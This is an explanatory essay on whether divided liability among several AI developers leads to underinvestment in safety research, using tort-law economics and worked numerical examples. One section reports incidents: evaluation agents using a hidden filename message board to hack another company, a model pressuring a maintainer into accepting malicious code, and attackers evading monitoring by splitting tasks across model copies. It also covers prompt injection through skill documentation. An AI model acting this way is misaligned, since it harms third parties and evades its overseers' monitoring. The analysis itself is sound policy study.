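# Shared liability and underinvestment in AI safety research when several developers contribute to a harm

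## The argument and the harms it concerns

When a product injures someone, a court can order its maker to pay, which gives the maker a reason to build it more safely. This incentive is weaker when several companies' AI systems contribute to the same harm. One company may train a model, a second may build an app on it, and the app may do business with a third company's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision). If a customer loses money, it can be hard to establish whose system caused the loss, and a company that has to pay may owe only part of it.

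In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies left to themselves will do too little about the risks of interacting AI systems. They reason that many of these risks are collective action problems, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to the others. They add that governments could fund research on these risks. The full argument draws on the economics of accidents and of knowledge, and requires a few terms from each.

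### Liability, care and research

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. If a chatbot helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner's loss is an externality of the chatbot company's business. Liability makes the company bear some of that loss. The relevant amount is the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in money. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million loss is an expected harm of $50,000.

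Whether a company has to pay for a harm depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. A firm that stores explosives, for instance, must pay if an explosion breaks its neighbours' windows, even if it took every precaution. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a sober and attentive driver owes nothing to a pedestrian who ran out from behind a bus.

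Other rules determine how damages are divided among several responsible parties. Suppose AI agents from two companies together cause a customer to lose $1 million, and a court assigns 70 per cent of the responsibility to one company and 30 per cent to the other. Under joint and several liability, the customer can recover the full $1 million from either company, which must then seek the other's share from it. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so if the second company is bankrupt, the customer does not recover the remaining $300,000.

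A company that worries about liability can spend money on care or on safety research. Care means using known methods to make its own system less likely to cause harm, such as running a standard set of security tests before a release. Safety research produces new knowledge about a risk or how to reduce it, such as why trading agents from different companies set off price spirals. Other companies can also use this knowledge. Once published, it is a public good, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. The textbook example is a lighthouse, whose light can guide any number of ships, whether or not they have paid. Public goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for while contributing little or nothing.

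### The argument step by step

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some harms from AI involve the systems of several independent developers.
2. For those harms courts divide liability among the developers, or cannot pin it on any of them, so each developer expects to pay less than if it had caused the harm alone.
3. Research that would reduce the harms helps every developer, including those that did not pay for it.
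4. Each developer therefore funds less of this research than is worth doing.
5. The developers will not close the gap by funding the research jointly.
6. Governments should therefore fund it.

Liability diffusion is the fall in expected liability at step 2. It happens when courts divide liability among developers or cannot assign it to anyone. Suppose five developers each expect to pay for a fifth of a harm, and a $20 million research project would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. A developer that funded the project alone would save only $10 million in liability, so none of them will. If all five contributed $4 million, each would come out $6 million ahead. Divided liability therefore blocks the research only if the developers also fail to cooperate, which is why the argument needs step 5. Cooperation does not solve the problem when courts cannot assign much of the liability. If courts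 can make the five developers pay for only a fifth of the harm in total, the project saves the group just $10 million, so they would not fund it even together.

Each step depends on a different kind of evidence. The record of AI incidents bears on step 1, but it is short, so evidence is also needed from other technical systems that many firms share, such as the stock markets that produced the 2010 flash crash. Step 2 is a claim about law and how companies respond to it. Accident law offers evidence on both, since legislatures have changed the rules for dividing liability and economists have studied the effects. Several recent works of legal scholarship deal with AI specifically. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive and its proposed but never adopted AI Liability Directive as official recognition of a gap, because both addressed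 the difficulty that injured people have in proving a case against an AI system.

Economic models of AI firms are also relevant to step 2. They usually distinguish an upstream provider, which supplies a general-purpose model, from a downstream firm, which builds a product on it. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but also lowers it indirectly, because everyone earns less and has less to invest. The provider may also pass its liability on to downstream firms through higher access fees, so the company a court orders to pay may not be the one that bears the cost.

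Step 3 depends on how much of one company's safety research its rivals can use. The number of safety papers companies publish is relevant to step 4, and the record of industry research consortia is relevant to step 5. Step 6 requires more than proof of a shortfall, because governments can fund the wrong projects and a better liability rule might achieve the same result for less money.

A version of the argument has reached governments through the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists, among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage, harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", which give private companies less reason to invest in safety. Many AI harms also fall on third parties,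 so companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that would reduce them. The report is more tentative about liability. It notes that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. It says the practical effect of these difficulties remains unclear.

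This supports steps 2 and 4 only in part. A harm can be delayed or hard to trace even when a single company is responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues' example of a cost to third parties is an AI system that makes intimate images of people without their consent, which needs only one developer. They also name competition, which is separate from liability, as a cause of low safety spending, because a firm that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. They make no policy recommendations, so steps 5 and 6 need support from other sources.

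Hammond and colleagues go further towards step 6, but they add a qualification that the basic argument leaves out. They expect companies to fund some of the shared groundwork unprompted. Common protocols for communication between agents, for example, make the agents more useful and so bring in revenue. Tools for reporting incidents and monitoring agents bring in little, and Hammond and colleagues expect companies to undersupply them. If this is right, the shortfall is uneven, and public money would help most where the knowledge isn't tied to a product.

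### Four kinds of multi-developer harm

A multi-developer harm is a harm to which the AI systems of two or more independent companies contribute. They can contribute in at least four ways, which differ in whether one developer alone could have prevented the harm. If one could have, a court has an obvious party to hold liable, but if none could have, greater care by any one of them may have made no difference.

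#### Agents from different companies interact

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report sorts deployments of agents by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each step away from a single governing organisation, any one company can apply fewer of the possible safeguards.

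Some failures between companies are mundane. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent interprets this as 18 bags for 7 March, while the supplier's agent interprets it as 18 crates for 3 July. Either developer could have prevented the mix-up by making its agent confirm the units and the date in full.

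Collusion on prices is harder to prevent, though for a different reason. Reid and colleagues describe several retailers on one online marketplace, each using an agent instructed to maximise its own seller's margin. Over many adjustments, the agents' prices come to reflect the fact that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level without the agents communicating, and shoppers pay more. Something like this has happened with simpler software. A study that Reid and colleagues cite found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors. In the marketplace example, a developer whose agent kept undercutting rivals could probably break the pattern. But the retailer using the agent profits from the high prices, so neither company has much reason to prevent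 the collusion.

In other interactions, a single developer can do very little. Reid and colleagues imagine a large population of shopping agents that all respond to the same small price cut by one insurer. The rush of new customers leads the insurer to raise its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, and that company then raises its price too. A developer that slowed down its own agents would make the price swings smaller but wouldn't stop them.

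Liability for this kind of harm often disappears for want of records. Each company keeps a log of its own agents' actions, but without a common way of identifying agents nobody can join the logs together. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents and tamper-evident logs in which each participant signs the record of what its agents did. Signed logs would make it easier to reconstruct who did what, so some of the liability that courts now cannot place is recoverable by engineering. (Building and testing such a system is itself a piece of work from which every developer would gain.)

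#### Many companies' models share a flaw

Models from different companies can have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Hammond and colleagues note that companies' training data overlaps heavily and that one model's output is increasingly used to train another. One shared weakness is that an agent reading a web page or a tool's documentation may carry out a command that an attacker has hidden there. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, commands in the documentation of add-on "skills" got past the safeguards of four major agent frameworks, the software in which a model runs as an agent. Attacks have also been confirmed outside the laboratory.

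A developer can prevent its own share of such a harm by protecting its own agents, but its rivals' customers stay exposed. Step 2 doesn't fit this kind of harm well, because a customer whose agent leaked a password has one company to sue, and that company may face the full cost of the customer's loss. Developers can still underinvest in research. If each of the five developers in the earlier example instead bears full liability for a separate harm to its own customers, and the $20 million project would save each of them $10 million, the sums are the same as before and no developer funds the project alone. For shared flaws, the public-good character of research (step 3) can therefore cause the whole shortfall without any liability diffusion.

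#### A fault passes from provider to product

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the underlying language model, and the app's developer adapts it using patient data from two unrelated hospitals. At least four organisations therefore shape the product, and if a summary leaves out a drug allergy, any one of them or a combination might have caused the omission.

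Hopkins and colleagues explain why faults are difficult to trace by treating the supply chain as a graph, in which each model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone builds from it. Adapting a model on new data mixes the upstream contributions together, so an investigator cannot simply take the product apart and find the faulty one. Different combinations of upstream choices can also lead to the same final behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which choice was at fault. In their formal analysis, an upstream provider can also change its model in a way that no adjustment by the downstream firm will undo, and the firm may then have to find another supplier to restore its product.

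The upstream provider could therefore often have prevented the harm alone, while the downstream firm sometimes could not. If the fault lies in the hospitals' data, neither AI company may have been able to see it. Bengio and colleagues add that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them at once. The victims are then many and scattered, but the fault has a single origin, and the provider has its own commercial reasons to find it. The provider and the downstream firm also have a contract that can specify who pays for what, whereas the makers of two agents that happen to interact online usually have no such agreement.

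#### Small contributions add up

The last kind is the hardest for a court. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how minor faults accumulate. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the original questions from the new text. It got about 96 per cent right at the start and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Both models came from one company, so the experiment shows how faults accumulate but not how blame is divided. On the open web, though, successive rewrites could easily come from different companies' models, and no single model would have done most of the damage.

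The same arithmetic applies to shared resources. In simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, agents drew on a fishery, a pasture or a similar stock that would renew itself if they took little enough. With neutral instructions, they quickly used it up in most rounds. A company that told its agents to hold back would lose out to companies that did not. Reid and colleagues also describe a slower and more speculative harm, in which organisations hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until people have lost much of their say over their own lives. Market forces do little to check this loss because it hardly shows up in any company's accounts.

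No developer alone could have prevented a harm of this kind, and better records would not change that. Reid and colleagues describe harms with "no decisive contributor against whom recourse can run". An investigator with complete logs would find a long list of companies that had each acted reasonably. Of the four kinds of harm, this one fits step 2 best, but its examples are the least certain because the largest is a forecast.

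### Many agents or many developers

Groups of agents have already caused serious trouble, though these events do not necessarily prove step 1. Anderson reviews three of them in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026).

In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. They coordinated through a hidden message board they had made from filenames in a compromised internal package manager (a system for distributing software). Some used exploits that others had posted there, and one agent's reasoning justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. In the second, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Separate copies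 of the model coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. In the third, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group evaded Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and giving those pieces to other copies of Claude.

None of the three incidents is a multi-developer harm, because each involved many agents from a single developer. In the OpenAI incident, someone seeking compensation from the developer would not have to work out which agent did what, because OpenAI made them all. OpenAI had also, as Anderson notes, switched off monitoring for the evaluations in question and used models with weakened refusals, so it made the relevant decisions about care too. The other two incidents also involved a government institute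 and a group of criminals, respectively. A court might well divide responsibility between either of those parties and Anthropic, but it would have no second AI company to consider.

The law on these cases is unsettled. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer on who is liable for the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that US law covers agents that go rogue. As of December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in the law, above all for the companies that develop the models.

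Hammond and colleagues separate two problems that such reports often conflate. The first is that it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for what a single agent does. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, a negligence claim may fail against both. The second is that, even when it is clear who is liable for each agent, it may be unclear how to divide liability for a harm that several agents caused. Hammond and colleagues think existing doctrine, such as joint and several liability, could help with the second problem. Only that problem concerns the number of developers. A company that escapes paying because the law on autonomous agents is immature has a weak incentive to be careful, but the remedy may be a clearer rule, and one court has shown that this can come quickly. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recounts that in June 2026 German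 judges held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

The difference also affects how to read the research literature. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so their survey covers risks that depend on having many agents, whether those agents are a thousand copies of one company's model or models from two companies interacting. A finding that groups of agents collude or spread errors is therefore evidence for step 1 only if it also holds for agents from different developers. Where it holds among one company's agents, that company has good reason to study the problem itself, since it would bear most of the blame.

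The number of organisations using the agents can also differ from the number of developers behind them. Reid and colleagues expect organisations that deal with each other to rely on the same few commercial models, often without knowing it. Two retailers whose pricing agents drift into collusion might both be customers of one AI company, which could then fix the fault for both at once. Conversely, a single business sometimes combines agents from several suppliers in one process. Market concentration therefore both strengthens and weakens the argument, because it makes a shared fault more damaging but also makes it more likely that one developer can repair it.

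The third incident could easily have become a multi-developer harm. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which models that were each safe in isolation could together carry out a cyberattack, because each performed one innocuous step. GTG-1002 gave all the pieces of its attack to Claude. If a group instead spread the pieces across four companies' models, each company would have only a fragment of the evidence and could plausibly claim that its contribution was harmless. If one of the four refused its step, the attackers could take that step to a fifth company.

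## When dividing liability reduces care

If attackers spread a break-in across four companies' models, a court would have to decide which companies should pay, and how much. Economists have studied such questions for decades, mostly for polluters, doctors and landlords. They find that dividing the damages can weaken every party's reason to take care. Whether it does depends on the legal rule and on how much the court can find out about each party's conduct.

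### Three firms and one harm

Suppose three AI companies sell purchasing agents that trade with one another, and mix-ups between the agents cost outsiders an expected $150 million a year. Each company could spend $20 million a year on care, for instance by running known tests of how its agent handles orders in unfamiliar formats. That would cut the expected harm by $45 million a year, whatever the other two did. All three companies can pay whatever a court awards. If they all took care, they would spend $60 million a year and prevent an expected $135 million of harm.

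This example assumes strict liability and a court that splits the damages equally because it cannot tell whose agent caused which mix-up. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Firms taking care | Expected harm | Each firm's share of the harm | Total cost to a careful firm | Total cost to a careless firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 105 | 35 | 55 | 35 |
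| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 25 | – |

A firm that spends $20 million on care lowers the harm by $45 million but its own share by only $15 million. This is true whether or not the other firms take care, so none of the three does. Each therefore pays $50 million a year, although each would pay only $25 million, including the cost of care, if they all took care.

Firms still buy precautions that are cheap relative to the harm they prevent. If the same care cost $14 million, every firm would buy it, because it would reduce each firm's share of the liability by $15 million. When n firms split liability equally, each buys only care that prevents at least n dollars of harm per dollar spent. With three firms, society loses the precautions that prevent between one and three dollars of harm per dollar, and with ten firms that range extends to ten dollars.

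Joint and several liability exposes every firm to the full $150 million, but it does not change the incentive to take care here. If the victims are equally likely to pursue any of the three firms, each has a one-in-three chance of paying everything, so its expected payment is still $50 million. If the firm that pays can recover the others' shares from them, each pays $50 million for certain. Taking care saves a firm $15 million in both cases. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) give the general result that, when all parties are solvent and strictly liable, joint and several liability has the same effect as several liability, and both lead to too little care.

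The result changes if victims always pursue the same firm, perhaps the richest, and that firm cannot recover anything from the others. That firm then takes care, because doing so saves it the full $45 million. The other two pay nothing, so they take no care. The expected harm is $105 million, which is less than under equal shares but still seven times what it would be if all three were careful.

If a court could trace each mix-up, the problem would disappear. Each firm would pay for the $50 million of harm that its own agent caused, or $5 million if it had taken care, so taking care would save it the full $45 million. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, illustrates the point with two careless hunters. If one hits a man's arm and the other hits his leg, the harm is divisible, and making each hunter pay for the wound he caused gives both the right incentive.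 If both hit him and either shot alone would have killed him, the harm cannot be divided. The signed logs that Reid and colleagues propose would make more harms divisible.

Dividing liability can reduce care even when a court can trace each party's contribution. In Kornhauser and Revesz's main example, two firms dump waste at one landfill, and each extra unit does more damage than the last. The court knows how much each firm dumped and divides the damage in proportion. Suppose the damage in dollars is the square of the number of units. If each firm dumps 10 units, the damage is $400 and each pays $200. If one of them dumps an eleventh unit, the damage rises by $41 but that firm's bill rises by only $31. The other firm pays the remaining $10 for waste it did not dump. Shared computer systems can behave the same way, since extra requests from one company's agents slow down a nearly full server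 far more than an idle one.

### Negligence gives a different answer

Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the law requires the $20 million programme from the example. If firms A and B carry it out and firm C does not, the expected harm is $60 million. A and B owe nothing, and under joint and several liability C owes all of it. Skipping the programme would save C only $20 million, so C takes care as well. Each firm also has reason to take care if all three start out careless, because each then expects to pay $50 million and can avoid that by spending $20 million.

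Landes and Posner (1980) derive this result in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*. Kornhauser and Revesz show that it holds even if C pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. In the example, that harm is $45 million, which is still more than the cost of care.

Whether liability is joint and several matters under negligence but not under strict liability. Suppose the court charges C for only a third of the extra harm and attributes the rest to A and B. The victims cannot collect the rest, because A and B did nothing wrong. C therefore skips care and pays $15 million. A second firm would still take care, because two careless firms would add $90 million of harm and each would owe $30 million. Several liability thus leaves one of the three firms careless.

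*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) sets out the conditions for the good result. The law must require the right amount of care, and firms must know in advance what it requires. The court must be able to observe the care each firm took and know which parties might have contributed. If these conditions held, everyone would be careful, and courts would hardly ever find several parties liable together. Yet in the 75 largest US counties in 1992, 68 per cent of product liability suits named at least two defendants. Some of those defendants had surely done nothing wrong, but the figure is hard to reconcile with everyone knowing the standard and meeting it.

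For AI companies, the standard of care is probably the weaker point. There is no settled view of how thoroughly a developer should test its agent against other companies' agents, and the legal commentators who wrote about rogue agents in 2026 found gaps in much more basic questions. A vague standard can weaken the incentive to take care. If C thought a court would find it negligent only three times in ten, it would expect to pay $18 million and would skip care. Care may be easier to observe, because a company that tests its agent keeps records, and a court can demand them even when nobody can reconstruct what happened between the agents. A regulator that set a minimum list of tests could therefore restore much of the incentive without having to trace any fault.

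### Why no division of the damage works

Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no formula for dividing the total, whether into equal shares or not, can make strict liability work as long as only that total is observable. The paper is about teams of workers who share what they produce, but the same reasoning applies to firms that share a bill.

A proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes (Border, 2004), applies directly here. Suppose the harm would be $15 million if all three firms took care, but it comes to $60 million because one did not. The court doesn't know which firm it was, and any of the three would have saved $20 million by skipping care. To deter all of them, the formula has to raise each firm's bill by at least $20 million when the harm rises to $60 million, for a total increase of at least $60 million. But the bills have to add up to the harm,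 which has risen by only $45 million. No formula can satisfy both requirements, even one with sliding scales or sudden jumps.

In this example the proof fails if care costs less than $15 million, which is why firms still take cheap precautions. But real firms can usually choose how much to spend, and then the problem arises whenever there is more than one firm. The right amount of care is the point at which spending one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of harm. For a firm to spend that much, the formula has to make it liable for the whole of that last dollar of harm. If this is done for each of three firms, together they pay three dollars for one dollar of harm.

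As Rasmusen (1987) explains, a party that shirks keeps the whole benefit of its reduced effort, while everyone shares the cost. Rasmusen also found that Holmstrom's result no longer holds if the parties are risk averse, meaning that they would pay to avoid a gamble. This could matter for joint and several liability, since a one-in-three chance of a $150 million bill may frighten a small company more than a certain bill for $50 million. Large AI companies have less reason to fear such a gamble, unless the bill is big enough to threaten them too.

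Negligence avoids Holmstrom's result because the court observes the firms' care as well as the total harm. It also doesn't require the firms' payments to add up to the harm. When all three are careful, they pay nothing and the victims bear the remaining $15 million. Courts have not always chosen rules with these properties. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) examined the many ways common-law courts apportion damages and concluded that several are inefficient.

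### Charging every firm for the whole harm

If liability shares that add up to the damage cannot work, a government could make the total liability exceed the damage. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) describes such a scheme for farms whose fertiliser and soil wash into the same river. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but cannot watch every field, and the weather also affects pollution levels. The regulator therefore sets a target for the river. When pollution exceeds the target, every farm pays a charge based on the whole excess rather than a share of it, and when pollution is below the target, every farm receives a credit.

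With a target of $15 million, the scheme charges each of the three AI companies one dollar for every dollar of harm above the target. If C skips care, the harm rises to $60 million and each company owes $45 million. Skipping care would save C only $20 million, so it takes care, and so do A and B. The regulator doesn't need logs and doesn't have to tell the companies which precautions to use.

The drawback is the size of the payments. If bad luck pushes the harm $50 million over the target, three careful firms pay a total of $150 million. If good luck brings the harm $10 million under it, the government pays out $30 million in credits. Without a target, each firm would pay for all the harm, so the government would collect $45 million for $15 million of damage. Firms facing such bills might leave the market, as Segerson acknowledges farmers could. The regulator also has to know what care costs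 and how much each party's care reduces the harm, which is hard in an industry whose products change every few months.

Collusion is a further problem. Suppose the three firms are already careful, and another measure would cost $30 million but prevent only $12 million of harm, so it isn't worth buying. It would still cut each firm's liability by $12 million, or $36 million in total, so firms acting together would buy it. More worryingly, they would save three dollars for every dollar of harm they jointly kept out of the records, and AI companies would be tempted to do this because they hold most of the records of what their agents do.

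Segerson also considers a fixed fine, which costs the government nothing in good years. Suppose each of three firms pays $25 million whenever the harm exceeds $30 million. If the other two take care, the third will too, because spending $20 million on care spares it the fine. If either of the others is careless, the harm exceeds the limit anyway, so the third firm would pay for care and still be fined. The firms can therefore settle into all taking care or all being careless, and they need some way to reassure one another.

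A laboratory experiment supports this. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006), Vossler, Poe and colleagues, including Segerson, tested the different charges and fines on groups of participants, with and without communication. Communication greatly affected the groups' performance and made the fixed fines more efficient. Company managers would face a harder task than the participants, because nobody could tell them in advance how much harm a given precaution prevents. Communication between companies would also make it easier to hide harm.

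Kornhauser notes that American antitrust law already makes firms that agree to fix prices jointly and severally liable for three times the harm. If three firms expect to split that sum equally, each expects to pay for the full harm, which is the incentive that Segerson's charge provides. But the rule requires an agreement, and the retailers' pricing agents that Reid and colleagues describe reach high prices without communicating, so their owners might never face it.

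### When one firm's care changes the value of another's

In the three-firm example, a firm's care prevents $45 million of harm whatever the others do. Often, though, the amount of harm a firm's care prevents depends on whether the others are careful. Carvell and colleagues compare the harm when two parties are both careless with the harm when only one is. Here, H(A) is the harm if only firm A is careless, H(B) is the harm if only firm B is, and H(AB) is the harm if both are, with no harm assumed when both are careful.

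- If H(AB) is greater than H(A) + H(B), the firms' care is a substitute. A's care prevents more harm when B is careless.
- If H(AB) equals H(A) + H(B), care is separable. A's care prevents the same harm either way.
- If H(AB) is less than H(A) + H(B), care is a complement. A's care prevents more harm when B is careful too.

In the misread coffee order described in Reid and colleagues' report, the agents' precautions were substitutes, because either agent could have prevented the error by confirming the units and date. Harm is separable when, for example, two companies' agents add entries to the same customer database and every wrong entry costs the same to correct. Precautions are complements when attackers need help with one step of a break-in and can get it from either of two companies' models, because one company's refusal achieves nothing unless the other also refuses.

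The next table gives invented figures for these cases, in millions of dollars. When both firms are careless, A has the right incentive if it pays for the harm its own care would have prevented, which is H(AB) minus H(B).

| | Harm if one firm is careless | Harm if both are careless | Payment that gives each the right incentive when both are careless | Payment under equal several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
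| Coffee order (substitutes) | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Shared database (separable) | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Attack with two possible helpers (complements) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

Several liability charges the firms too little for the coffee order, so they take too little care. It charges the right amount for the database and too much for the attack. If both companies help the attackers, each should pay zero, because a refusal by one would have prevented nothing once the other had helped. Both firms stay careful because a firm that is careless on its own still pays the full $30 million.

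Joint and several liability does no better on the whole. Carvell and colleagues assume that one of the two parties is much richer and always ends up paying the full award. That party then tends to take too much care, and the other too little. The coffee order is an exception because it needs only one check, so nothing is lost if the second firm does nothing. Even then, the richer firm may not be the one that can check most cheaply.

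The most troubling case for AI is when developers' precautions are complements. Each company will refuse to help attackers if it expects its rivals to refuse, but it may take less care if it believes another company will help them anyway. Raising damages does little to change that belief. Shared tests that show which companies' models refuse would do more.

### What happened when American states changed the rule

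Starting in the mid-1980s, most US states restricted joint and several liability. A victim could then usually collect the whole award from a defendant only if that defendant bore some minimum share of the responsibility, often half. If the simplest version of the diffusion argument is right, these restrictions should have caused more accidents.

An example in Kornhauser and Revesz illustrates how dividing liability can reduce care. A victim has a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and an independent 50 per cent chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the victim can expect $50. Under joint and several liability, the victim can expect $75, because a win against either defendant is enough to collect the full $100. Moving to several liability cuts each defendant's expected payment from $37.50 to $25, which should reduce the care they take.

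Carvell and colleagues tested this with every US death certificate from 1981 to 2004. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. That left falls, drownings, suffocations, fires and similar accidents, which killed about 17 people per 100,000 each year. They compared changes in death rates in states that reformed the rule with changes elsewhere in the same years, adjusting for each state's long-run trend and for differences in age, income, alcohol consumption and other factors.

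The reform reduced the accidental death rate by 2.8 per cent, or 3.4 per cent after adjusting for other changes states made to liability law in the same period. Nationwide, that would mean roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year. The effect grew with time, reaching 4.6 per cent for reforms more than five years old. It was concentrated among children under six and people aged 65 or over, with no clear effect on working-age adults. Carvell and colleagues suspect that landlords and others like them did more to prevent falls.

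Several checks support a causal interpretation. Death rates did not start to fall in the two years before a reform, as they might have if safer states were more likely to reform. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount, so better medical treatment is unlikely to be the cause. Deaths in car accidents did not fall. The check on overdoses is less informative because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect several times larger than the one on other accidents.

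*Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012), the published version of the study, explains how a reform that lowers liability could make people more careful when some parties are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a handyman without savings leaves a stair rail loose in a wealthy landlord's building. Under joint and several liability, the landlord pays for everything and gains little by proving that the handyman was at fault. After the reform, any share of the blame that the landlord can shift to the handyman is deducted from what the landlord owes. The handyman now has to expect the cost and trouble of going to court, which is a reason to fix the rail properly.

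This is plausible, but data on deaths do not show who became more careful. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) suggests other ways in which limits on liability could save lives. Makers of safety equipment and medicines may lower their prices, and people may look after themselves better when they expect less compensation. Either change could reduce deaths without defendants taking more care.

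Rubin and Shepherd also did not find the fall in deaths. Their main estimate for this reform, from data for 1981 to 2000, was a 2.1 per cent rise, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate varied with the data and method they used. When they included car accidents, it was a statistically significant rise of 2.7 per cent. When they allowed for a separate trend in each state, as Carvell and colleagues did, it was a fall of 1.4 per cent, again indistinguishable from zero. Another method implied that the reform cut deaths by a third, which is not credible.

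The later study is probably the better guide. Carvell and colleagues checked the text of each statute and court decision, whereas Rubin and Shepherd relied mainly on a list from a campaign group, the American Tort Reform Association. Rubin and Shepherd also kept overdoses in their data, although these were rising for reasons unrelated to liability. Still, a 3 per cent effect that appears in one careful study and not in another is modest evidence. It casts doubt on the prediction that deaths would rise, but does not establish that this kind of reform generally saves lives.

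The two studies agree about a different reform, in which some states began to deduct insurance payments from the damages a defendant owes. This reduces what the defendant pays without bringing anyone else into court. Both studies found that accidental deaths rose, by 4 to 5 per cent where the deduction was automatic in Rubin and Shepherd's data and by a similar amount in the other study. So expecting to pay less does seem to reduce care when nothing offsets the effect.

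Some evidence from medicine also supports the idea that dividing liability can strengthen incentives. Carvell and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Currie and MacLeod of US birth records from 1989 to 2001. It found that after states moved away from joint and several liability, doctors performed fewer Caesarean sections and there were fewer complications. The hospital is usually the defendant most able to pay in such cases, so the reform exposed doctors to more of the liability. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of this literature, Iizuka's study of hospital records also found fewer preventable complications.

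Not every medical result fits this pattern. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* found that older patients with a torn shoulder tendon were 5 percentage points more likely to have surgery in states with the reform, and attributes this to surgeons responding to lower liability. If so, the reform reduced the pressure on those surgeons. But the study compares states that may differ in many other ways, and more surgery is not necessarily worse care.

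All of these studies compare ways of dividing liability among a given set of defendants. None compares harms that have several contributors with similar harms that have only one, so they do not directly test step 2 of the argument, which requires that liability diffusion reduce care.

### Applying this to AI companies

The American explanation applies only when a rich party and a poor one both influence the harm, as is often the case in AI supply chains. A large upstream provider may supply the model behind a healthcare app built by a firm with ten employees. Under several liability, the provider would have a reason to show what the app developer did wrong, and might be able to do so using its contract and usage records. The small developer would then have more reason to test its product. Under joint and several liability, the victim would probably collect from the provider, whose care would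 matter most.

Which rule is better depends partly on who can supervise whom. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, which discusses the construction industry, reports that economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can control the others, as a main contractor controls subcontractors. They lean towards proportionate shares where the parties act independently. An upstream provider is sometimes in the main contractor's position because it can set conditions for its customers and cut them off. Two companies whose agents meet online have no such control over each other, which favours proportionate shares. But a court would find those shares hardest to work out in such cases, so it might fall back on equal ones, which would weaken incentives as in the three-firm example.

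The American reforms offer little guidance when all the contributors are large and solvent, because no small contributor is escaping the lawsuit. The outcome then depends on whether the court uses strict liability or negligence and on what it can observe. The small number of leading AI companies limits how much dividing liability reduces care. If three of them share a harm equally, each still benefits from precautions that prevent more than three dollars of harm per dollar spent, and a young industry may have many such precautions left to take.

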